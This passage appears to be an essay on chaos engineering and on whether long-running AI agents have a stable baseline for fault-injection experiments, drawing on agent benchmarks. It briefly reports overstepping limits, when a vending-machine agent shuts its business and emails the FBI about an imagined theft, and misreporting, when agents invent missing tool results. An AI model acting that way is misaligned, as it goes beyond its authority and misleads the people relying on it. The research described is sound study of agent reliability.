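Some chaos engineers claim that their experiments find "unknown unknowns", meaning problems that nobody knew to look for. Meiklejohn (2022), in *What is Chaos Engineering?*, objects that anyone who injects a fault must already know that it can happen. For example, engineers who make a bookmarks service fail already know that it can fail, but they don't know how much the failure matters. In Meiklejohn's view, they are investigating a known unknown, which is a question that they can state but can't yet answer.

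Meiklejohn also argues that the bookmarks experiment combines two questions that engineers should ask separately. One is whether the home screen still loads when the bookmarks are missing. A developer can answer this while writing the code, by replacing the bookmarks service with a stand-in that returns an error. The other is whether people still choose to watch something when the screen shows, for example, a list of trending films instead. He compares this to split testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users. He sees value in asking that question in production, but only after developers have checked that the error handling works.

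In *Chaos Engineering or Software Testing?*, Meiklejohn (2023) prefers that engineers first simulate the failure of each service a program depends on and fix what breaks. Only then should they crash a service, to try to disprove the belief that the program can handle any failure. He argues that starting with a random crash tests too much at once and makes bugs hard to reproduce. Meiklejohn has a stake in this approach because he developed Filibuster, a tool that tests applications by injecting faults into them. Still, his final step is very close to what Rosenthal calls an experiment, since engineers state an assumption about the system and try to prove it wrong. The two men disagree mainly about how many problems engineers should leave until that step.

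Meiklejohn is right that engineers know the fault, but there may be much they don't know about how it leads to its effect. In the thread-pool experiment, they knew that calls could be slow but not that the time limit was too long, so in testing a known unknown they also learned something they hadn't asked about.

The Netflix engineers also note in their O'Reilly report that calls to a service can fail because of faulty new code, overload, a wrong setting or someone switching the service off by accident. If the rest of the system keeps working when engineers make those calls fail, it should keep working whatever the cause, even one nobody has thought of. This holds only as far as the injected failure resembles the real one, and the resemblance was not close enough in the Netflix incident in which a service's servers were missing from the directory. The engineers recommend injecting underlying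 causes as well, because this can reveal resources that several programs share, often to the surprise of the teams involved.

### What real incidents teach

Lorin Hochstein co-wrote the Netflix paper that defined chaos engineering and wrote the second version of Chaos Monkey. He was optimistic about the method at first, and in *Antics, Drift, and Chaos* he presented it as a way to identify weaknesses before they lead to outages. In his slides about Netflix, he reported that the team had found vulnerabilities, but that its rules of thumb for choosing faults limited the experiments. He later worked on reliability at Airbnb, and in InfoQ's *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems* he explains why he came to find real incidents more interesting than injected faults.

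His main reason is that a real incident usually has several causes that happen to coincide, while a chaos experiment typically injects one fault at a time. He says he has never seen anyone inject several at once, and that there are too many combinations to cover. Suppose a system has 100 possible faults, and engineers run one 30-minute experiment after another for 40 hours a week. Testing every fault separately would take 50 hours. Testing all 4,950 pairs would take about 62 weeks, and testing all 161,700 groups of three would take almost 39 years.

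Hochstein also values incidents for what they reveal about ordinary operation. People use a system in ways its designers didn't expect, and later changes undermine the assumptions behind the original design. Engineers rarely have time to look into this until something breaks. In what some colleagues call Lorin's Law, he conjectures that once a system is fairly reliable, its large failures start either with someone trying to fix a smaller problem or with a component that was supposed to improve reliability. The retry storm is similar, since retries are meant as a safeguard.

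Hochstein still sees a use for experiments. If a team refuses to let Chaos Monkey switch off a machine because its service would go down, the team has found a weakness without running the experiment. After the team fixes it, repeated experiments can show whether a later change has brought the weakness back. But he thinks most of the benefit comes earlier, when engineers design their software to survive the fault.

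This is one engineer's experience, though he is unusually well informed. Real incidents at Netflix would probably also have looked complicated to him even if the experiments were valuable. By the time Hochstein joined, Chaos Monkey had already exposed the weaknesses that appear when a single machine fails, and once engineers had fixed those, the remaining outages would mostly have had more complicated causes. His account is good evidence that engineers learn less from single-fault experiments as a system matures, but it doesn't show that they learned little from them at first.

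### Chosen faults and visible effects

Meiklejohn and Hochstein are both concerned mainly with the fault: whether engineers thought of it, and whether it resembles what happens in real life. It matters just as much whether the chosen measure can register the effect. *Chaos Engineering* (2020), a later book by Rosenthal and Nora Jones with the same title as the Netflix paper, includes a chapter from Microsoft with separate headings for known and unknown events, both with unexpected consequences. Adding the question of whether anyone would see those consequences gives four cases:

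| | The measure registers the effect | The measure misses the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers chose the fault** | Calls to the bookmarks service fail and fewer viewers start a video. The experiment reveals a weakness. | Viewers keep starting videos while the service leaks private data. The experiment passes. |
| **Nobody chose the fault** | A real outage stops viewers from starting videos. An alert goes off, but there is no control group. | An unforeseen defect leaks private data while videos keep playing. Neither an experiment nor an alert reveals it. |

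A chaos experiment works best when engineers chose the fault and the measure registers its effect, because they then know what caused the change.

In a real outage, the measure may show that something is wrong, but engineers have to work backwards to the cause. Hirschorn describes an outage that affected about 25 of Condé Nast's websites, which shared much of their software. Visitors saw error pages, and at one point engineers estimated that 8.5% of requests were affected. The trouble had started two hours before anyone mentioned it in the company chat. After trying several explanations, the engineers found that the software managing their servers was making too many address lookups, which had overloaded the address system.

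Hirschorn complains that chaos experiments are contrived because engineers have to imagine them beforehand, while real incidents are surprising by nature. She would like software to generate experiments at random and inject several faults, either in sequence or at the same time. This could reveal combinations that nobody would have picked. It would also make the choice of experiments depend less on engineers' guesses, which matters because, according to O'Reilly's *Microsoft Variation and Prioritization of Experiments*, that choice has an outsized effect on how a company applies the method. But the software can only use faults that someone has built into it, just as Chaos Monkey can only switch machines off. Random faults also don't help engineers see effects that their measure misses.

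### A service that keeps streaming while it leaks data

Suppose a video service uses a separate program to check which account a request belongs to. Engineers make calls to this program fail for 1% of users and predict that SPS will not change. When the check fails, the home screen shows the most recently cached page, even if it belongs to someone else. The affected users now see strangers' names and viewing histories.

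Their videos still play, so SPS is the same in both groups. The number of errors stays low because the fallback always returns a page, and the home screen may even load faster from the cache, so the experiment passes. If the engineers have automated it, each run leaks more private data and makes them more confident in the service. This example is invented, but the mechanism resembles the cache at Netflix that returned one program's error to others. People eventually notice an error, but every program involved would treat a stranger's home screen as a normal response.

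Adding more users to the experiment would not solve this. In the earlier calculation, a pass raised confidence because the experiment was less likely to pass if there was a weakness. Here, the chance of a pass is 95% whether or not the service leaks data. By Bayes's rule, engineers who were 90% sure that viewers' data was safe should still be 90% sure after a pass.

A simple check that compares the account that made the request with the account on the page would expose the leak at the first affected request. But somebody has to think of privacy before the experiment and add the check, which security engineers would be more likely to do. O'Reilly's *Security Chaos Experiments* extends the method to security and also distinguishes experiments from tests of a known outcome. Even in security experiments, engineers who measure data leaks have already decided that a leak is a harm worth looking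 for.

### Three senses of discovery

The disagreement comes partly from the word "discovery", which can mean finding an unexpected result, cause or kind of harm.

A chaos experiment is designed to detect unexpected results. The engineers predict that the steady state will hold, and the experiment can show that it doesn't, even if they hadn't suspected a weakness. Such a result is a discovery even if, as Meiklejohn says, the question was a known unknown. It fits well with Rosenthal's description of experiments as a source of new knowledge.

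An experiment can also lead engineers to an unexpected cause, but only with further work. Comparing two groups shows that the fault made a difference, but not how. The prediction relied on several assumptions, such as that the fallback works, that the time limits are short enough and that no important resource is shared with another service. If SPS falls, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, and engineers need time to find out which. Meiklejohn reports that Netflix disabled Monocle, its program for designing experiments automatically, two months after launch because teams weren't dealing with the large backlog of issues it created.

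This approach also reveals only the causes that the injected fault sets in motion. Engineers may learn why a slow call brings down a program, but they won't learn about a trigger they never injected. Some causes come to light before an experiment begins. Condé Nast's engineers role-played failures for a long time before they caused any, and Hirschorn says this quickly revealed several services that some of them hadn't known about.

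A steady-state experiment gives engineers no systematic way to discover an unexpected kind of harm, because they choose the measure beforehand and that choice determines which harms can count against the hypothesis. Meiklejohn's objection applies here in a stronger form than he gave it, because the engineers need to have thought of the harm as well as the fault. They might still notice the leaked viewing histories, perhaps because a customer complains or someone happens to open the home screen during the experiment. In their O'Reilly report, the Netflix engineers advise teams to ask afterwards whether anything unexpected happened. That is good advice, but the question is exploratory, and the answer depends on what people happened to look at.

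Exploration without a hypothesis can work when the harm is easy to recognize. Hirschorn's teams ran basic trials sending traffic to China and found that about 20% of the data packets never arrived. They hadn't expected this, but they could tell it was a problem without a record of normal behavior, because packets are supposed to arrive.

Other surprises are harder to recognize, and finding them depends on people reporting what they see. In StaffEng Podcast's *Lorin Hochstein (Netflix)*, Hochstein says that "Resilience is about the stuff that isn't visible through the metrics." He describes in *OOPS! Learning From Surprise at Netflix with Lorin Hochstein* a project that encouraged Netflix engineers to write up surprises in their daily work, even those that had not affected customers or the business. He found that small incidents can be easier to learn from than large ones because the company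 is in less of a hurry to close them.

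## What a long-running agent lacks for a steady state

Most of what an agent does over several weeks is harder to judge than Hirschorn's lost packets, so an experimenter would want to compare it with the agent's usual behavior. But a single agent on a single long job may not have any usual behavior. When researchers run the same agent several times from the same starting point and inject no fault, the results often differ widely.

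### Fault-free runs of the same business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for products, orders them from wholesalers by email, sets prices, and tells a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. Each step is simple. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but it ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has to keep anything older in notes or a database.

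Each model ran the business five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with $476. The runner-up, o3-mini, averaged $907. Both models had a run in which they sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 thanks to one successful run, while its other four failed within a few days. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844.

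Many of the failed runs began when the agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email, although they could arrive later that day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but in the shortest Claude run the agent declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a theft. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. A run with Gemini 2.0 Flash also stalled, but more than 800 messages later the agent noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

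If an experimenter tests such an agent by delaying a delivery and its business then collapses, the delay may not be the cause, because the business can also collapse when every delivery arrives on time.

The models in that study are now old, and Andon Labs, the company behind it, has since built a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this version, which lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its headline score is the average balance over five runs, which doesn't show how much the runs varied. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In slides from a talk at an AI Engineer conference (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finishes with the most money, and GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Fable 5 only late in the run, so stopping earlier would have reversed the ranking of those two.

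Some of the spread in the original study came from the simulation itself, because a language model wrote the wholesalers' replies and the sales figures included random noise. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, removed most of this. Their agents start with ¥100,000 and run up to four online stores for a simulated year. Fixed rules decide what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, so an agent that repeated its actions exactly would meet the same customers and the same prices. Only the wording of the suppliers' messages and the advertised delivery times can still vary. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each, including these six:

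| Model | Average final assets (¥ thousand) | Standard deviation (¥ thousand) | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 689 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 130 | 2 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 14 | 0 of 5 |

Both of GPT-5.5's bankrupt runs ended on day 17, before any revenue had reached the account. Qwen3.7-Max never went bankrupt, but its best year ended with ¥358,790 and its worst with ¥6,290. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Kimi K2.6 were much steadier, with standard deviations between a fifth and a quarter of their averages. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but they show that wide variation is common and that its degree differs between agents.

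### How identical starts lead to different results

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced such differences back to individual words. They gave coding agents 500 problems from real software projects, each with automated tests that check the solution. They ran 12 combinations of model, surrounding software and settings through the problems ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst runs.

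Setting the model's temperature to zero did not remove the gap. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the calculation slightly. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. In the first run, the agent then planned to search for a piece of code, looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it planned to check the project's source code, searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

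The model reads its own earlier output at every step, so a small difference between runs can keep growing. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs of longer jobs to differ more for this reason, but they did not test it. They also used agents that kept their whole history in context, whereas an agent that works for weeks has to drop or summarize most of it.

For short tasks, the average over a large set can be fairly steady. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports three full runs of its tests with each of two models, and the standard deviation of the overall success rate was 1.2 percentage points for one model and 0.7 for the other. But *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs can have nearly the same overall success rate and different results on many individual tasks. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score on one task ranged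 from 0 to 0.679, although the software environment was reset to the same state before each run.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this disagreement for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Average scores across tasks stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a problem. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs in which four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences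 of actions on identical inputs.

A company whose agent handles thousands of separate conversations can hope for a steady success rate. A job that lasts weeks is more like a single task, and its result can differ greatly from one attempt to the next.

### An open goal and few independent events

The Netflix experiments need an agreed measure of output, and the simulated businesses have one because their designers told the agent to make money. An open-ended job has no obvious measure. The debugging assistant from the beginning might close 20 bugs in a week, or it might close two and reorganize a module so that fewer bugs appear next month. The second week may be the better one, even though the count of closed bugs is lower.

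Even when an agent's goal is clear, measuring progress toward it can miss poor decisions. In the online-store simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money but came 16th of 18 in avoiding fraudulent suppliers, to whom it paid about 18% of what it spent on orders. An experimenter who measured only final assets would treat this as normal. The effects of a decision can also be delayed. *Business Arena* (2026) describes business as a setting in which feedback arrives late, decisions affect one another's results, and the world changes whether or not the agent acts. A poor week may result from an order placed a month earlier, and a fault injected on Monday may not affect the balance until long after the experiment ends.

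The need for many independent events is harder to meet. An agent takes thousands of actions, but the 1,300 messages in which o3-mini failed to call a tool amount to one failure, much like the television that retries 30 times. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If each result has a correlation of ρ with the one before, and the dependence fades steadily from there, then n results tell an experimenter about as much about the average as this many independent ones:

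n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

If the debugging assistant completes 600 small tasks in three weeks and the correlation between neighboring results is 0.9, those results provide about as much information as 32 independent ones.

Each independent result requires another full run of the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its runs, and a fault lowers this to 65%. Detecting the drop takes just under 1,380 runs in each group, using the same formula, significance level and power as in the Netflix example. At eight hours a run, that is roughly 11,000 agent-hours per group. The large service in the earlier example, with 1,000 attempts per second and 1% of users in each group, would collect as many attempts in a little over two minutes.

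One group would also need about 34 billion tokens if each run used 25 million, as in the vending-machine study. That is more than Bjarnason and colleagues used for all of their 60,000 attempts.

A large effect takes far fewer runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes about 90 runs per group. The business simulations use five runs per model, and with five runs per group, only a very large fall would be detectable. If all five runs without a fault succeed, at least four of the five with the fault must fail for the difference to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples.

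For a measure such as money, the approximate number of runs in each group is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the fall that the experimenter wants to detect. To detect a 10% fall in final assets, an experimenter would need about 76 simulated years per group with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1,500 with GPT-5.5. These figures are rough because they rest on standard deviations from five runs, and bankruptcies make the results very unlike a bell curve. Still, the difference is large enough that a test that would be demanding but possible with one agent would be close to impossible with another.

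### An average over runs and the course of one run

Netflix's curve of video starts is close to stationary. A process is stationary if it keeps the same statistical pattern over time, apart from known cycles such as the daily rise and fall of an audience. Engineers can therefore use last Tuesday's curve as a guide to what this Tuesday's should look like.

There is no reason to expect an agent that learns, forgets and changes its surroundings to be stationary. In the online-store simulation, 16 of the 18 models bargained worse with honest suppliers in the second half of the year than in the first. For 17 of the 18, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year. Fan and colleagues offer several explanations, including that earlier prices dropped out of the models' context and that the models made little use of the notes that could have preserved them,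 but their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

If experimenters knew when and why an agent changes, they could correct for it, as Netflix does for the time of day. Backlund and Petersson tested one plausible cause, a full context window, by comparing the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day it stopped making sales. They found a correlation of only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after its window was full. With only nine models this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that a full window alone explains the decline.

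More runs may not supply the pattern that a single run lacks, because their average can be steady without describing any one of them. Suppose there are ten copies of a shop. Seven make sales every week from the start, and three never sell anything. The average is stationary, since 70% of the shops make sales in any given week, but no shop makes sales in 70% of its weeks. A process is called ergodic if the average over one long run matches the average over many runs, and these shops are not ergodic. Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs, one successful and four that failed almost at once, came close to this pattern.

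The average can also mislead when profits are reinvested. An agent might start with $500 and each week have an equal chance of gaining 50% or losing 40% of its money. The average over many such agents grows by 5% a week and reaches about $6,300 after a year. But an agent that has 26 good weeks and 26 bad ones ends the year with about $32. A few very lucky runs account for most of the average. An experimenter who took that average as normal would conclude that something was badly wrong with a typical agent, even if nothing had disturbed it.

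### No second world and no second first time

Netflix can form a control group because it has millions of viewers to divide. The debugging assistant has one codebase and one history. A new assistant would not be comparable because it would lack the original's three weeks of notes. A second assistant that started on the same day would have diverged from the first by now, and if the two shared a codebase, each would keep encountering the other's changes.

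A control group of different agents also wouldn't help much with the last condition, a fault that engineers can repeat. *Game Days for Agents*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that chaos engineering assumes the same fault will cause the same failure each time, and that agents break this assumption. After a tool times out, an agent may retry on one occasion, use a different tool on another, and invent the missing result on a third.

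The post presents no data, and it makes ordinary software sound more predictable than it is. A retry storm, for example, depends on the exact timing of thousands of requests. Netflix doesn't need every viewer to react the same way to a failed call, because it compares rates across large groups. An experimenter could do the same with an agent by injecting the timeout many times and counting how often the agent retries, switches or invents.

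It is hard to give the same agent the same fault twice, because the first fault can change how the agent behaves. After one timeout, the debugging assistant might write a note that the search tool is unreliable and stop using it. A second timeout would then affect a more cautious agent, or have no effect because the assistant no longer calls that tool. To repeat the experiment properly, someone has to restore the agent to its state before the first fault.

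### Copying the agent's saved state

Restoring the agent in this way is also the best available substitute for a control group. The experimenter lets the agent work normally for three weeks, saves its complete state and then starts several copies from that point:

1. Pause the agent between two tool calls. Save its context, memory and files, along with any running programs and the state of the services it uses.
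2. Start several copies from the saved state and check that they really match.
3. Let some copies continue without a fault, and measure how far apart they end up.
4. Inject the fault into the other copies, and see whether they differ from the fault-free copies by more than the fault-free copies differ from one another.

The result means little without the third step. Suppose two fault-free copies of the debugging assistant typically differ by four in the number of bugs they close in a week. If a copy with a fault closes five fewer bugs than one without, the fault may have had no effect.

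Some of the necessary software already exists. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of an agent's files and running programs together with that of the remote services the agent has affected, including services that can't save their own state. The system can then start separate branches from the saved point without disturbing the original.

*RippleCP* (2026) uses copies to experiment on coding agents. It starts two branches from the same state, saves an extra checkpoint in one, and then stops both with the same failure at the same point in the work. Comparing their recoveries shows how much the extra checkpoint helped. The branches run in random order so that a change in conditions between runs doesn't always favor the same branch. But the saved state contains only the agent's files, its transcript and the facts it has discovered, so if the agent had left a test server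 running, the copies would start without it.

Experimenters should therefore measure how well a copy matches instead of assuming that it does, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues. The paper proposes running a fixed set of actions on the restored copy and on a reference, and deciding beforehand how often the two must agree. It also distinguishes exact replay, in which two copies produce identical output, from a weaker standard, in which outcomes vary from run to run but each is as likely in one copy as in the other. An agent whose model runs on shared servers will seldom achieve exact replay, because outputs can differ even at temperature zero. Experimenters then have to rely on the weaker standard, which takes many copies to check.

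To measure the full effect of a false tool result, an experimenter also has to copy the agent before the result arrives. Suppose a tool gives the debugging assistant a false result, and the assistant deletes a file because of it. If the experimenter only removes the false result from the transcript afterwards, the file will still be missing, and the corrected transcript will no longer show why.

Another method uses fewer resources and avoids copying the environment. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that records the responses an agent receives during a clean run, then runs the agent again with one response changed. It judges the second run with checks designed for that type of fault, so it doesn't depend only on the difference between the two runs. This suits short tasks well, but the recording contains no response for a call the agent didn't make the first time. The more strongly an agent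 reacts to a fault, the more such calls it is likely to make.

Copying the agent still requires many runs, but each one is shorter because the copies share the same first three weeks. Differences that would have arisen in those weeks also no longer add to the spread between runs. However, the result applies only to one agent at one point in its history. A fault that does no harm in week three may do a lot of harm in week five, when the agent's notes are different.

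### Where real people and live websites respond

All of this works in a sandbox, an environment where the agent's actions affect nothing outside it. The experimenter controls everything in the sandbox and can reset it. Outside a sandbox, two copies of an agent act on the same world.

Suppose an experimenter copies an agent that buys stock for a real shop and injects a fault into one copy. Both copies email the same supplier. The supplier receives two orders from one customer and asks why, or notices that demand has doubled and raises the price. If one copy buys the last 50 units, the other finds them sold out. The fault-free copy is then no longer a control, because the other copy has changed the conditions in which it works. Running the copies one after the other doesn't solve this. The experimenter can restore a database between runs, but the supplier will still remember the first order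 and the website may show different prices the next day.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recognizes this limit. According to the paper, researchers in a physical field study normally have to build a digital representation of the situation they observed before they can create branches from it, and they should label the result accordingly. Even in a fully digital world, a branch that changes only one factor doesn't prove what caused a difference, and researchers still need repeated runs and controls.

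Simulated people can replace real ones, as the suppliers do in the business simulations. The results then depend on how well the simulation imitates the behavior relevant to the fault. A simulated supplier with fixed bargaining rules can show whether an agent overpays after losing its price records, but unless it also models impatience, it can't show whether a real supplier would lose patience with an agent that asks the same question three times.

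### Whether services differ from agents only in degree

One could fairly object that this holds agents to a standard Netflix never met. Netflix's software and catalog also change constantly, and its engineers chose what normal meant instead of discovering it. According to Basiri and colleagues, the engineers considered "works properly" too vague to test, so they focused on availability. They also relied partly on intuition, developed over many hours of looking at the graph, to decide which fluctuations were worrying. On this view, an agent's owner can likewise choose a measure and call its usual range normal.

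The objection is right that weekly profit is no more arbitrary a measure for a shop than video starts are for Netflix, and both leave out things that people care about. But a chosen measure may not be regular enough to serve as a steady state. Netflix's engineers could see that video starts followed nearly the same curve every week, despite all the changes. If the curve had varied more, they would have needed another measure. The owner of a long-running agent can check a measure in the same way, but the simulated businesses suggest that it will often be irregular.

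Netflix's service changes constantly, but the changes usually reach the control group and the fault group alike, so they cancel out in the comparison. Most people who want to watch a film tonight will also do so regardless of what happened to a small group of users yesterday. But an agent causes much of the change in its own work, so a fault on Monday can alter the tasks, notes and files it has on Tuesday.

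Netflix doesn't always have a control group either. When its engineers redirect a whole region's traffic, the other regions have to absorb it, so every part of the service is affected. The engineers predict that video starts will hardly change, and they can test this without a control group because the pattern is regular enough that they know what the curve should look like. The news website whose traffic jumps after an earthquake has a less regular pattern, but a control group can partly make up for that. A single agent on a long, open-ended job has neither a regular pattern nor a control group.

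Still, many agents differ from a web service only in degree. A company that runs 10,000 agents for 10,000 separate shops can assign a fault to some of them at random, and the share of shops that make a sale each day may be as steady as any metric Netflix tracks. The owner of a sandboxed agent can run as many copies as they will pay for. Better models could also lower the cost by making runs more alike, although Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases.

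More computing power does not help when one agent has worked for weeks with real people on a job that nobody will repeat. If its results get worse after a fault, its owner can see the decline but has no run without the fault to show whether it would have happened anyway.

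## Task success as a baseline for injected faults

Many agents have more repetitive jobs. A booking agent may get thousands of similar requests a day, and a program can then check the database to see whether each booking is right. For such work, the share of tasks the agent completes when nothing has gone wrong can serve as the baseline, as video starts do at Netflix. An experimenter runs the same tasks with and without a fault and compares the two success rates.

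This is the best argument that agents have a normal, and it meets the five conditions fairly well. The checking program supplies an agreed output. Starting every run from the same state makes the runs roughly independent and provides a control group. Software between the agent and its tools can deliver the same fault as often as needed. Single runs still vary a great deal, as single viewers do, but only the rate over many runs has to be predictable, as it was in MM-ToolSandBox.

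### How ReliabilityBench sets up a test

Aayush Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* follows this plan closely. It has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task consists of an instruction, a small simulated database in a known state, a set of tools, and a verifier, a short program that inspects the database at the end. One instruction is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database lists two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the agent succeeds if the cheaper one ends up with a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. The verifier does not check the steps the agent took or the wording of its reply.

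Gupta varies three things:

1. **Repetition (k).** The agent attempts each task k times from the same starting state. The experiments use two attempts.
2. **Wording (ε).** A light change, ε = 0.1, swaps in synonyms, reorders the conditions or writes the date differently. A medium change, ε = 0.2, also adds irrelevant details, paraphrases the request or includes a correction partway through. The meaning stays the same, so the same verifier applies.
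3. **Faults (λ).** At λ = 0.2, the only level above zero in the experiments, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. Half of these faults are timeouts or rate limits, meaning that the tool refuses because it has had too many requests. The rest are incomplete responses, responses in an unexpected format and out-of-date data.

The combined measure, R(k, ε, λ), is the chance, averaged over the tasks, that all k attempts succeed at rewording level ε and fault level λ. R(2, 0, 0) is the agent's normal. The steady-state hypothesis predicts that R(2, 0, 0.2), with faults but the original wording, will be about the same.

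Gupta chose the fault frequencies, whereas *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* takes them from real incidents. The choice affects the result because agents encounter more faults on tasks that need more calls. At a fault rate of 17.5% per call, an agent has a 32% chance of at least one fault in two calls and a 62% chance in five. Without faults, the scheduling tasks took 2.1 calls on average and the travel tasks took 5.4, so a larger drop in success on the travel tasks wouldn't mean that agents handle each fault worse there.

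### Eight successes in a row

The chance that all k attempts succeed is known as pass^k. Gupta takes it from τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of simulated customer service. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes eight attempts in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Two agents with the same average success rate across different tasks can differ in how consistently they complete each one. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent has a much steadier normal, and its owner can give the tenth kind of task to a person.

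To estimate pass^k for one task, an experimenter runs it n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains no failure:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 9/45, or 20%, while raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%. Ten runs are too few for a reliable estimate. *ReliabilityBench*, with two runs per task in each condition, can estimate pass^2 but nothing higher.

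Faults look larger in pass^k than in the plain success rate. If a fault lowers success from 90% to 85%, pass^8 drops from 43% to 27%. But the drop in pass^8 is harder to detect, because each observation takes eight runs. By the formula from the Netflix example, at the same significance level and power, an experimenter needs about 680 runs per group to detect the drop in the plain rate, and about 140 blocks of eight, or 1,120 runs, to detect the drop in pass^8. The plain rate is therefore better for finding out whether a fault did any harm, though pass^k is good for describing what a customer who relies on the agent every day will experience.

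### What ReliabilityBench found

Gupta tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and ran each in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds a step where the model reviews its failures. Gupta did 480 runs per model and another 320 to compare types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

In the headline result, success with Gemini fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original instructions to 88.1% (141 of 160) with medium changes to their wording. The rewording caused this drop, not faults. Each set of 160 includes runs with and without faults. Elsewhere the paper labels 96.88% as the fault-free baseline, but only 80 runs with the original wording were fault-free, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives that percentage.

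Gupta reports that injected faults lowered task success by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and by 10 with Reflexion. A drop is plausible, but its size is hard to check. In the comparison of fault types, the two designs together succeeded in 96.25% of runs with a mixture of faults at the same intensity. Adding 7.5 to 10 points to that rate would put fault-free success above 100%, so the two results must come from different conditions. Gupta doesn't explain how they differ.

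The comparison of fault types has no fault-free runs and uses the mixture of faults as its reference. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, because agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs when the only faults were rate limits and in 79 of 80 when they were timeouts. That gap is weak evidence, since Fisher's exact test gives a gap at least this large about 21% of the time when there is no real difference. *ReliabilityBench* has a good experimental design, but its results provide little evidence of how much faults lower an agent's success.

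### One clean run as the baseline

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares results task by task instead of comparing overall rates. It tests three multi-agent systems, one that writes code, one that answers questions about tables and one that shops on a simulated website. It injects 15 types of fault by changing the agents' instructions, altering their outputs or misdirecting their messages. Each system first attempts every task once without a fault. The Robustness Score considers only the tasks solved in that run and is the share of them that the system still solves with the fault.

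The coding system scored above 93% when messages were duplicated, sent in circles or delivered to the wrong agents, because its software filters messages before any model reads them. It scored 0% when the altered instructions told agents to trust each other's output unconditionally. With the same fault, the table system scored 71% using DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% using the stronger GPT-5. Jia and colleagues attribute this gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly.

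Leaving out tasks that a system couldn't solve anyway is sensible, but one success doesn't show that the system can solve a task reliably. The shopping system with GPT-5 solved 37.8% of its tasks in the fault-free run. In the extreme case where every task had a 37.8% chance of success on each run, a fault with no effect would get a Robustness Score of about 38% and appear severe. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true score for a harmless fault would be higher, but measuring how much higher requires a second fault-free run. The coding system with GPT-5 hardly has this problem because it solved 99% of its tasks without a fault.

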